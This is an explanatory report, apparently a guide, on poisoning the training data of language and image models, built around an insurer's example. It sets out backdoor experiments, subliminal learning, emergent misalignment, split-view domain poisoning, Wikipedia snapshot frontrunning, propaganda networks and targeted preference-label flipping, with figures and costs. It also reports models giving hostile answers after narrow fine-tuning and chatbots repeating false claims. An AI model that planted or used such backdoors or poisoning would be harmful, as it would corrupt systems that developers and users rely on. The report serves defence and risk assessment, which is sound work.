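Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts. They did five runs with 250 documents, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, and none succeeded. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 documents and the rare string produced the command within 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish. The amount of bad data that is enough for a simple effect therefore seems far too small to teach a specific action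 that must survive post-training, at least in models of this size.

Their results don't fit a rule based on count alone either. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% within 32 attempts, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens reached 0.8% and a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion reached 0.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied a lot, so chance may explain much of the difference. Still, the results don't justify planning a defence on the assumption that fewer than 250 documents are harmless, or that 250 are always enough to change a model.

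The effect of model size is better supported. The attack was more successful on larger models for both triggers, with the same amount of text and the same poisoned share. The researchers expect large commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, which is plausible but extends a trend from three small models. Commercial developers also often give high-quality data more weight in a stage between pretraining and post-training, which this experiment did not include.

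### When clean training switches a backdoor off

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 in which the model should refuse. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples, or 2% of them, was enough for the backdoor to work more than 90% of the time.

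They then trained the models on clean preference data, some with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method in which a separate scoring model guides the training. This brought the success rate close to zero in all four models, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights.

The backdoor could come back if someone had also poisoned the preference data. In the smallest model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect after clean DPO. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. The paper counts both as 1.5% poisoning, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they don't represent equal numbers of examples. With PPO, poisoning even 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself, but poison in the preference data brought back the fine-tuning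 backdoor in the larger models.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. However, in their three-stage experiment, which placed clean DPO between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, the later poison did not revive the backdoor. Clean training may therefore remove more of the backdoor than a test after one stage reveals, or it may suppress the backdoor too strongly for this particular attack to reactivate it.

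Clean post-training left the agents' backdoor almost untouched but switched this one off, most likely because clean training removes what it directly contradicts. The two experiments differ in several ways, however, and no study has varied them one at a time. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, and their preference data trained the models to handle harmful requests safely. These examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, so their gradients would have overlapped and pulled in the opposite direction. In the agent experiment, the clean stages taught safe conversation and correct shell commands, but nothing in them penalised the attacker's command where the trigger appeared.

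Other results support this. The German backdoor faded quickly once Souly and colleagues trained the model not to answer in German. They report that Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors producing gibberish survived fine-tuning and preference training, while those producing compliance with harmful requests mostly disappeared. Safety training routinely targets harmful compliance but rarely gibberish.

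The amount of poisoned data probably contributed as well. Sanderson and colleagues used between about 20 and 180 poisoned examples in fine-tuning, while the agents had seen hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents. The stage at which the data enters training might also matter, but backdoors introduced late can survive further training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors by fine-tuning, and these survived standard safety training, especially in larger models.

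If this explanation is right, a buyer should ask a supplier what the post-training covered. At the insurer, the worst outcome is an agent that releases payments it shouldn't. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would do little against a backdoor that causes this, because releasing payments is an ordinary part of the agent's job. The insurer could add its own fine-tuning examples of payments the agent must hold back, but these would help most if they resembled the situation the attacker had in mind, which the insurer doesn't know. The insurer doesn't need to know that situation to set a limit on payments that the agent cannot change.

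### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In the examples so far, adding clean data either made no difference or partly countered the bad data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it made a backdoor much stronger. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

In the main experiment, the researchers instructed a model of 8 billion weights to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for users with one particular name, which served as the trigger. A filter kept only correctly formatted lists, so the 5,000 examples contained no German words. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With 100,000 of these clean lists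 added, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that contained the trigger name and 0% of prompts with another name or none.

Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the German answers. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4.0% of answers. When the researchers held the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when all the data was poisoned.

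The effect also occurs outside number lists, for example with photographs of handwritten digits. The poison was a set of images of 0 to 4 with a small patch in the corner and the false label 7. A small classifier trained on it labelled 9.8% of other digits as 7 when they carried the patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the clean data has to resemble the poison to strengthen its effect.

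The insurer example illustrates this explanation. Suppose a set of claims falsely labelled "honest" are all for windscreens and all from one garage. If these are the only windscreen claims in the data, the classifier can learn to associate the honest label with windscreens, the garage, or both. If the data also includes correctly labelled windscreen claims from other garages, many of them fraudulent, being for a windscreen no longer predicts that a claim is labelled honest, so the classifier associates the label with the garage.

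Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model with two features, one for the task (writing number lists) and one for the trigger (the name). A penalty discourages the model from moving far from its original state. Relying on the task costs less than relying on the name, because the task is a much more prominent part of the input. With poisoned examples alone, the model therefore credits the task, and the trait doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. The fraction of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt includes the trigger is

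$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q says how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty resists crediting the task and the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a to 50 and c to 1,500.

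With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the last term in the denominator is 1,500/50 = 30, so L is 1/31.3, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks that term to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3% however many there are. With only 100 poisoned examples, the middle term is 15, so L is only about 6% even with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. In the real experiment too, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists before it learned the backdoor.

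The formula matches the general shape of the results, but it isn't a confirmed mechanism, because the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect. It also predicts that poisoned examples alone should never teach the trait, yet a second, smaller model learned it from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones. Nor does the formula account for the German backdoor failing to form when the researchers replaced the usual optimiser (the method that computes each update) with plain stochastic gradient descent. Apart from the digit classifier, all the experiments fine-tuned two small models, mostly by a method that trains only a small set of added weights. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in pretraining.

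Souly and colleagues found that clean data made hardly any difference, which is compatible with Clarke and colleagues' result. Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples showed the unwanted output directly after the trigger, and all of their training sets already contained clean data to contrast with it. Even in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, extreme dilution weakened the effect once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

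This undermines a natural check on purchased data, which is to fine-tune a small model on the supplier's dataset alone and see whether it misbehaves. The number lists would have passed that test. Training a trial model on the full mixture intended for the real one would be safer, but it requires a training run for each new mixture, and someone must still think of testing prompts that include the trigger. The researchers propose removing or standardising features that mark where data came from, such as templates or tags, before mixing sources. Removing the names eliminated the German backdoor in all nine settings they tried, but they knew what to remove in those cases and haven't tested the proposal as a defence against an unknown trigger.

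### The share of poison and general quality

The share of poisoned data matters more when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a language model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share of its pretraining data grows. They didn't measure backdoors. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether the data contained poison, and found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

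$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where ε is the poisoned share, C is a constant and the exponent a determines how quickly damage grows with the share. If a is 2, doubling the share quadruples the damage. If a is 1, it doubles it.

The exponents in the experiments weren't whole numbers, whereas simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. In that theory, ideal training ends with the weights at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. Poisoning a small share ε of the data moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues prove that a fractional exponent can't generally arise under these smooth conditions.

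Their alternative starts from data in which a few rare examples carry much of the information. In their simplified model, training limits how strongly any one example can count. A higher limit keeps more of what the rare clean examples teach, but it also gives poisoned examples more leverage. Choosing the best compromise for each share of poison produces a fractional exponent. Its value depends on a number q that describes how rare the extreme examples are, and on how much data there is for each feature the model must learn:

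- Where data is scarce, the exponent is q/(q + 2). A feature has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can dominate it.
- Where data is plentiful, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. Each feature receives some poison, but many clean examples dilute it.

For q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with plentiful data. If a team removes half of the poison from its data, the damage falls by 75% under the smooth theory, but by 50% with plentiful data and only 29% with scarce data. Partial cleaning would therefore help least on rare subjects, where a model has few good examples to learn from.

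This is a prediction from a stylised model, and simulations of that model confirm it. Applying it to real language models requires further assumptions about how they train, which the researchers leave to later work. In their own language models, the exponent also changed with model size and training length, so a team can't apply a value from the paper to its own data. A result about average quality also doesn't rule out backdoors, since 250 documents can plant one even when they are too small a share of the data to change the average much.

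### Harmless-looking and model-generated data

The number lists in the German experiment are an example of subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. According to Clarke and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues (2026) showed that a model with a preference for owls can pass it on through sequences of numbers. This works only if both models start from the same base model. Reviewing the data doesn't help much, because the sequences contain nothing about owls.

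In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, and it became misaligned on every kind of prompt they tried, giving harmful or hostile answers in areas the data didn't cover. Harmless training data can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on outdated names for American birds, and the model began to answer like someone from the 19th century. One interpretation is that training strengthens whatever general character best accounts for the examples, and that this character then shows in all the model's answers.

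Mixing in ordinary data can hide misalignment. When Clarke and colleagues added a trigger to the financial advice and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, after the usual remedies for emergent misalignment, models behaved well on ordinary prompts but badly again on prompts that resembled the original training data.

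Dilution can work against subliminal learning. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated the transfer by taking a quarter of the data from a model without the trait. The German experiment had the opposite outcome because its poisoned examples shared a name that the clean ones lacked. If a feature distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones, the clean examples help the model identify that feature; otherwise they just contradict the poisoned ones. Data from several sources nearly always contains such features, for instance a product name, a customer group or the layout of a template.

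Many firms now fine-tune on text that another model wrote, because it costs less than paying people. Suppose the insurer has a large model write 20,000 sample answers for its staff assistant. Checking the answers for errors and offensive content would be useful, but every example in the German experiment would have passed that check. The trait came from an instruction to the generating model, and the finished data contained no trace of it.

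The insurer should therefore record which model wrote each example, which base model it came from and what instructions it had. It should also test the generating model directly for unwanted traits, which may be easier to see there than in the examples it wrote. If the assistant and the generating model have different base models, Cloud and colleagues' result suggests that subliminal transfer is unlikely. Using different base models gives no protection against the kind of shift that the bird names caused, because those names came from a book published in 1838 rather than from a model.

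## Checking data at collection

The insurer can ask its own staff which model wrote the sample answers for its assistant. Outside data comes with less information about its history, and the insurer may never learn who last changed it. Checking data when it arrives still saves the most work, because a team that rejects a file then has no model to retrain. The possible checks depend on the source.

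| Source | Who can write to it | Checks on arrival | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Site owners, anyone who can post a comment, buyers of lapsed domains | Compare with earlier crawls, look for agreement between independent sites | Original poison, since no trusted copy exists |
| Public dataset | Its curator, and whoever controls the pages it draws on | Compare hashes with the curator's | Errors that the curator let in |
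| Purchased feed | The supplier and the supplier's own sources | Verify the sender, compare with the last delivery | Changes further up the chain |
| Partner file | The partner's staff and customers | Verify the sender, compare with records held in-house | False records that agree with each other |
| User feedback | Any user | Count contributions per account | One person with many accounts |

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), an Atlantic Council paper, recommends "Know Your Supplier" checks. It points out that access controls and encryption don't stop the poisoning of training data. An authenticated supplier can send an encrypted feed full of false records. The NSA guidance suggests requiring suppliers to certify formally that a dataset contains no known compromised data, but a supplier who has never looked for any could honestly do so. A buyer learns more by asking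 who can edit the records and what the supplier removed from the last delivery.

Files from partners raise the same problem. Suppose a network of repair shops sends the insurer a monthly file of completed repairs. A valid signature shows that the network sent the file, but not that the records are accurate. The shops wrote those records, and some of them would like lower fraud scores. Comparing the file with invoices the insurer has already paid is a better check.

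### Comments on other people's pages

Web crawls have the most writers, since even a carefully run site may carry text from strangers. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a pretraining dataset. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped the comments for planted ones in their own copies and ran these through an open data pipeline. The step that extracts text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that were left passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance for any crawled page is therefore

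$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, so the planted text made little difference.

Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try 100,000 to 1 million pages to place 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. However, the planted comments were much shorter than the documents in that experiment, averaging 37.5 words, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text. The estimate also doesn't account for defences against automated posting that aren't visible in a saved page.

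In a separate test of the effect on models, the researchers pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on data in which 0.1% of the tokens praised one company over a rival. The largest model then favoured that company in 71.5% of test pairs, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. Planted comments probably could not supply even 0.1% of the tokens. If a typical page had 1,000 words, comments on 0.13% of pages would make up about 0.005% of the text.

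A developer can strip comments before training, or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Stripping them would remove useful text, such as corrections from readers. The NSA guidance is stricter, and recommends that organisations not use web-crawled data for now if they lack the resources to check it.

### Web addresses that change hands

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, because storing billions of images is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the curator looked at them. Whoever owns the domain can change the image while the caption stays the same. When an owner lets a domain lapse, anyone can buy it and serve new images from the old addresses.

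Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, named this weakness split-view poisoning and measured it in ten datasets. For $60 a year or less, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.1% of COYO-700M, or about 750,000 images. This was already possible on the day COYO-700M was released, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its maintainers spent collecting it.

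The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose domains an attacker could buy for $1,000 in total. The attack made a model trained on this copy misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time, although the replaced images were only 0.00025% of the data and the captions were unchanged.

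Researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the method. In one dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and new images. The owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

The paper's proposed remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes. The curator publishes a hash for each image, and the user's download program discards any image whose hash doesn't match. Six of the datasets have since added hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, gained an option to check them. Three large datasets published after the paper first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. A team therefore has to find out whether its dataset includes hashes and whether its download script checks them.

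Hash checks also discard a lot of good data, because sites resize and re-encode images for ordinary reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of the images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

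### Edits just before a snapshot

Wikipedia has a different weakness. Its editors usually correct vandalism quickly, but its datasets come from periodic snapshots. If a snapshot captures a malicious edit, the edit stays there permanently, even if an editor removes it from the site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning poisoning. The English snapshots started on fixed days of the month and went through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when a given article would be captured, usually to within about half an hour.

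They combined the errors in these predictions with records of how long editors took to undo bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. The researchers made no edits, and say that limits on editing speed and bans on accounts would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. Still, the estimate shows that a targeted attack on a few articles would have had a fair chance of succeeding, especially since an attacker could try more than once. Most of the other language editions they studied were easier to poison, with estimates of up to 25.3%.

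Carlini and colleagues suggested saving articles in random order, or delaying a snapshot's release to include trusted editors' corrections. A day's delay would let editors catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. In May 2025, the NSA guidance still described them as taken twice a month at known times. The guidance relies on the same paper, so this is weak evidence that nothing had changed. A company that trains models on Wikipedia can use the public edit history to remove text that editors deleted soon after the snapshot.

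### The intake procedure

The same procedure works for any outside delivery, though some steps will be short for a small file.

1. Record the source. Note the supplier or address, the version, the time of download and who requested it.
2. Compare hashes. Get the expected value through a separate channel, because someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it.
3. Quarantine the delivery in a store that no training job or retrieval system can read.
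4. Sample it by hand. Include records from every contributor whose volume has jumped since the last delivery.
5. Admit or reject it. One named person decides and writes down why.
6. Sign the admitted version, so that any later change will show.

Random sampling finds little when the poison is rare. If a share f of the records is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

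The repair shop's sixty false claims made up 0.06% of the insurer's data. A random sample of 500 claims would include at least one of them about 26% of the time, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as false. A random sample of five from this shop's hundred claims would include at least one false claim about 99% of the time. But checking five claims from each of 2,000 shops would take 10,000 reviews, so step 4 concentrates on contributors whose volume has jumped. An attacker could avoid such a jump by adding claims slowly.

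A matching hash proves that the data hasn't changed since somebody computed the hash, but not that the data was true or harmless at that time. The sixty claims would pass a hash check every night, because nobody altered them after they entered the database. A curator who computes hashes months after reviewing the images may certify a poisoned image if its domain changed hands in between. Hashes are most useful when someone trustworthy examined the data at the time of hashing. Nobody does this for a web crawl, and the NSA guidance suggests looking for agreement between sources instead, for instance by accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites.

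### The Pravda network

Agreement between websites is weak evidence for a claim if one organisation runs them all. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 sites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter out these sites, reports that the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach human readers.

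Other Russian operators had similar aims. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, describes leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One project called for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The plans are good evidence of intent but don't show that any model changed.

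The best-known evidence of an effect is an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. But seven of the ten cited specific Pravda articles, according to PCtipp's report on the audit, *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. This suggests that those seven found the articles through live search while answering, since they would have been less likely to name an article if the claims had come from training.

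Later studies also point to search as a source of false claims. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers. One claim concerned the capture of a Ukrainian village, which Russian state media reported in July 2026. Mistral's answers described the situation as of August, so the claim was almost certainly too recent for the model's training data. The 70% figure does not apply to ordinary questions, because GDI chose subjects on which a search would find little besides Kremlin-aligned sites.

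Search doesn't always lead chatbots to the Pravda network either. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports a test by the German broadcaster NDR in which chatbots cited Pravda for only 2 of 30 questions. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so the chatbots may have used Pravda without citing it, and a missing citation is not evidence that a claim came from training.

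An effect on trained models is plausible but unproven. The network has published far more than 250 documents, and Graf and colleagues showed that one-sided text can shift a model's preferences, though clean fine-tuning removed most of the shift in larger models. Nobody outside the big developers knows how many of the articles get through their filters. Asking a model the same questions with search switched off would help test for this effect. A stronger test would compare two models trained on the same data, except that only one model's data includes the network's articles, but this is expensive and needs a developer's cooperation.

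Blocking the known sites is worthwhile but not enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though 34 questions are too few to detect a modest effect. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained reviewers labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Language models that read the content did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

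### Protest poisoning

Some people poison public data because they object to AI companies taking it. The Poison Fountain project, which began in January 2026, offers website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead crawlers to corrupted data. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, 2026). The data includes code with logic errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) collected nearly 2,000 responses from the service, about half of them code, and found that most of the text imitates technical documentation.

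Other tools, such as Nepenthes, trap crawlers in pages of nonsense text generated by imitating the word patterns of real documents. Iocaine, described in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026), feeds fake text to the scrapers that overload websites and is meant to make large-scale scraping unprofitable. Such a tool can succeed without damaging any model if the company running the crawler decides that the site isn't worth scraping.

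Nobody has shown that these projects have made a commercial model worse. Nonsense is the easiest kind of poison to remove, since developers already filter for text quality. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, this rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. Code that looks normal but contains a subtle error would probably be harder to filter, so Poison Fountain's approach may work better than a nonsense generator.

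AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports the one visible success, which again involved search. A campaign of false posts put the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. A Reddit group devoted to such poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that specialised systems in hospitals and banks are more exposed than big chatbots because they use narrower data with fewer checks. The article offers no measurements, but its argument makes sense for general quality, which depends on the share of bad data. A few hundred trap pages would be a negligible share of a crawl of billions but could be a sizeable part of an insurer's collection of repair manuals.

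Artists can protect their pictures with Glaze and Nightshade, which add faint patterns that people hardly notice. Glaze is meant to stop models from copying an artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to mislead models that train on the picture. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed similar patterns by asking ordinary image generators to clean up the pictures. This worked against six schemes, including Mist, which also protects artistic style. They didn't test Glaze or Nightshade, which may also be vulnerable. Removal tools keep improving, and artists can't add better protection to copies that others have already downloaded.

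A company that finds such a pattern in an image it has collected should leave the image out, because the owner has clearly objected. Crawling only sites that permit it would also avoid most of the traps.

### Systems that learn from their users

User feedback is the only source in the table that an organisation's own product creates. The best-documented case of hostile feedback is still Microsoft's chatbot Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut Tay down after 16 hours online because hostile users had led it to post offensive tweets. Tay's changes were public and obvious, but feedback that shifts a model on one narrow subject could go unnoticed for much longer.

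The basic control is to limit how much any one user can contribute. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor. If each account can add at most three examples to the training data, an attacker needs 17 to 30 accounts. Getting that many is hard if every account requires a contract or an identity check, but fairly easy if an email address is enough. The limit should apply to an account's total contribution, because a daily limit only slows the attacker down.

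At the insurer, it makes more sense to limit uninvestigated training claims per repair shop than per claimant. The shop's original record was 30 fraudulent claims out of 40. Suppose the classifier may train on at most ten uninvestigated claims from any shop. The estimated chance of fraud then can't fall below 30/50, or 60%, unless investigators clear more of the shop's claims, so the shop stays flagged no matter how many small claims arrive or who sends them. The drawback is that an honest shop with a bad early record also stays flagged for longer. The limit also wouldn't stop the owner from opening a second shop with no history of fraud.

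The NSA guidance applies the same security standards to user feedback as to training data, so feedback should go through quarantine and sampling like any other delivery. This rules out a model that learns from each conversation as it happens, as Tay did. A week's delay would give staff time to spot a burst of similar corrections, but the model would always be a week behind its users. The delay does more harm to a fraud classifier that retrains every night, since a new kind of fraud could continue for a week before the model learned from it. The insurer could avoid most of that harm by delaying only the default labels and letting investigated claims through at once.

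## Controlling labels and human feedback

An insurer that sends investigated claims straight into training relies on its investigators to label them correctly. Some labels will be wrong because an investigator misjudges a hard case, rushes through the queue and accepts whatever the form suggests, or marks a friend's fraudulent claims as honest. The training program handles all of these labels the same way. The damage depends mostly on whether the errors consistently favour the same outcome.

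### Random and coordinated errors

If investigators mislabel 10% of all 100,000 claims at random, they make 10,000 errors. On average, 3 of the repair shop's 30 fraudulent claims get the label "honest" and 1 of its 10 honest claims gets the label "fraudulent". That leaves 28 fraud labels among 40 claims, so the estimated chance of fraud falls from 75% to 70%, which is still above the 50% alarm threshold. An attacker could silence the alarm by mislabelling only 11 of the shop's fraudulent claims, which would lower the estimate to 19 out of 40, or 47.5%.

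In general, if a share p of a group's claims is fraudulent and investigators flip a share ε of all labels at random, the expected share of fraud labels is

$$p + \varepsilon\,(1 - 2p)$$

As long as ε is below one half, this lies between p and one half, so random errors pull estimates towards one half but, on average, not past it. They still do harm, especially in small groups, where a few errors can decide the outcome. The image network that Garima and colleagues trained with 10% wrong labels lost more than six percentage points of accuracy.

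Honest mistakes can be correlated. If the guidelines wrongly tell investigators to treat hail damage as low risk, all of them will make the same error on the same claims. Careless work can also introduce bias. An annotator (a person who attaches labels) who always picks the first of two answers favours whichever answer the software lists first. Shuffling the order turns that bias into random noise and takes almost no effort.

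### Errors in test labels

Wrong labels also distort the tests used to detect bad models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a trained model's predictions to flag implausible labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

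Random errors at this rate have little effect on a comparison between models on a test with two classes. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 92.0%, and one with 97% would score 93.9%, so the better model would still score higher. Errors with a shared cause can reverse the ranking, as the repair shop's false labels did once they were in the test data too. If the 3.3% all came from the mistaken rule about hail, a model that had learned the mistake would outscore an otherwise equal one that judged hail claims correctly. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in practice. When they corrected the wrong labels, larger models often did worse than smaller ones on those images, probably because the larger models had learned to reproduce systematic errors.

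A team should therefore take the most care in labelling the test set, which is usually small enough for two people to label every item independently.

### How a preference becomes behaviour

Preference labels have no column for the truth, only a record of which of two answers to a prompt x an annotator judged better. Training usually assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring the first answer depends only on the gap between the scores. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, write this assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, as

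$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } z \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring response an 88% probability. In the older method, a separate scoring model, called a reward model, learns scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

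Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The score of an answer becomes β times the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write it now than at the start. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

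where π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant. In words, the loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Nothing else in the formula says what a good answer is.

Flipping a label swaps y_w and y_l. Suppose the expression inside σ is 2, so the model already favours the better answer. A correct label pushes the model further in that direction with a strength of 1 − 0.88 = 0.12, whereas a flipped label pushes it back with a strength of 0.88. Because the two pushes are in opposite directions, the flip changes the push by exactly 1, and it would do so for any other value of the expression. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a general version of this result for log-linear models, in which an answer's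 score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Each flip shifts the gradient by a constant amount that depends on the two answers but not on how far training has progressed. An attacker or a defender could therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins.

### What flipped labels did in experiments

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, measured how much it matters which preference labels are flipped. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion weights on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They used patterns in the model's internal activity to rank the pairs by how strongly each one taught the model to favour safe answers, then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked pairs. For comparison, they flipped the same number of labels at random. The table gives the reward models' scores on a standard safety test.

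| Labels flipped | 1 billion weights, chosen flips | 1 billion, random flips | 3 billion weights, chosen flips | 3 billion, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 93.2 | 86.9 | 94.7 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 84.2 | 94.5 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 92.0 | 82.2 | 93.9 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 92.8 | 75.1 | 93.9 |

About 510 chosen flips damaged safety far more than 5,100 random ones. The chosen flips also left scores for ordinary conversation close to those of the clean models, so a general quality test would not have detected them. A cruder method, which picked pairs by the reward model's own scores, was easier to notice because at 5% it cut the smaller model's conversation score from 89.4 to 57.5.

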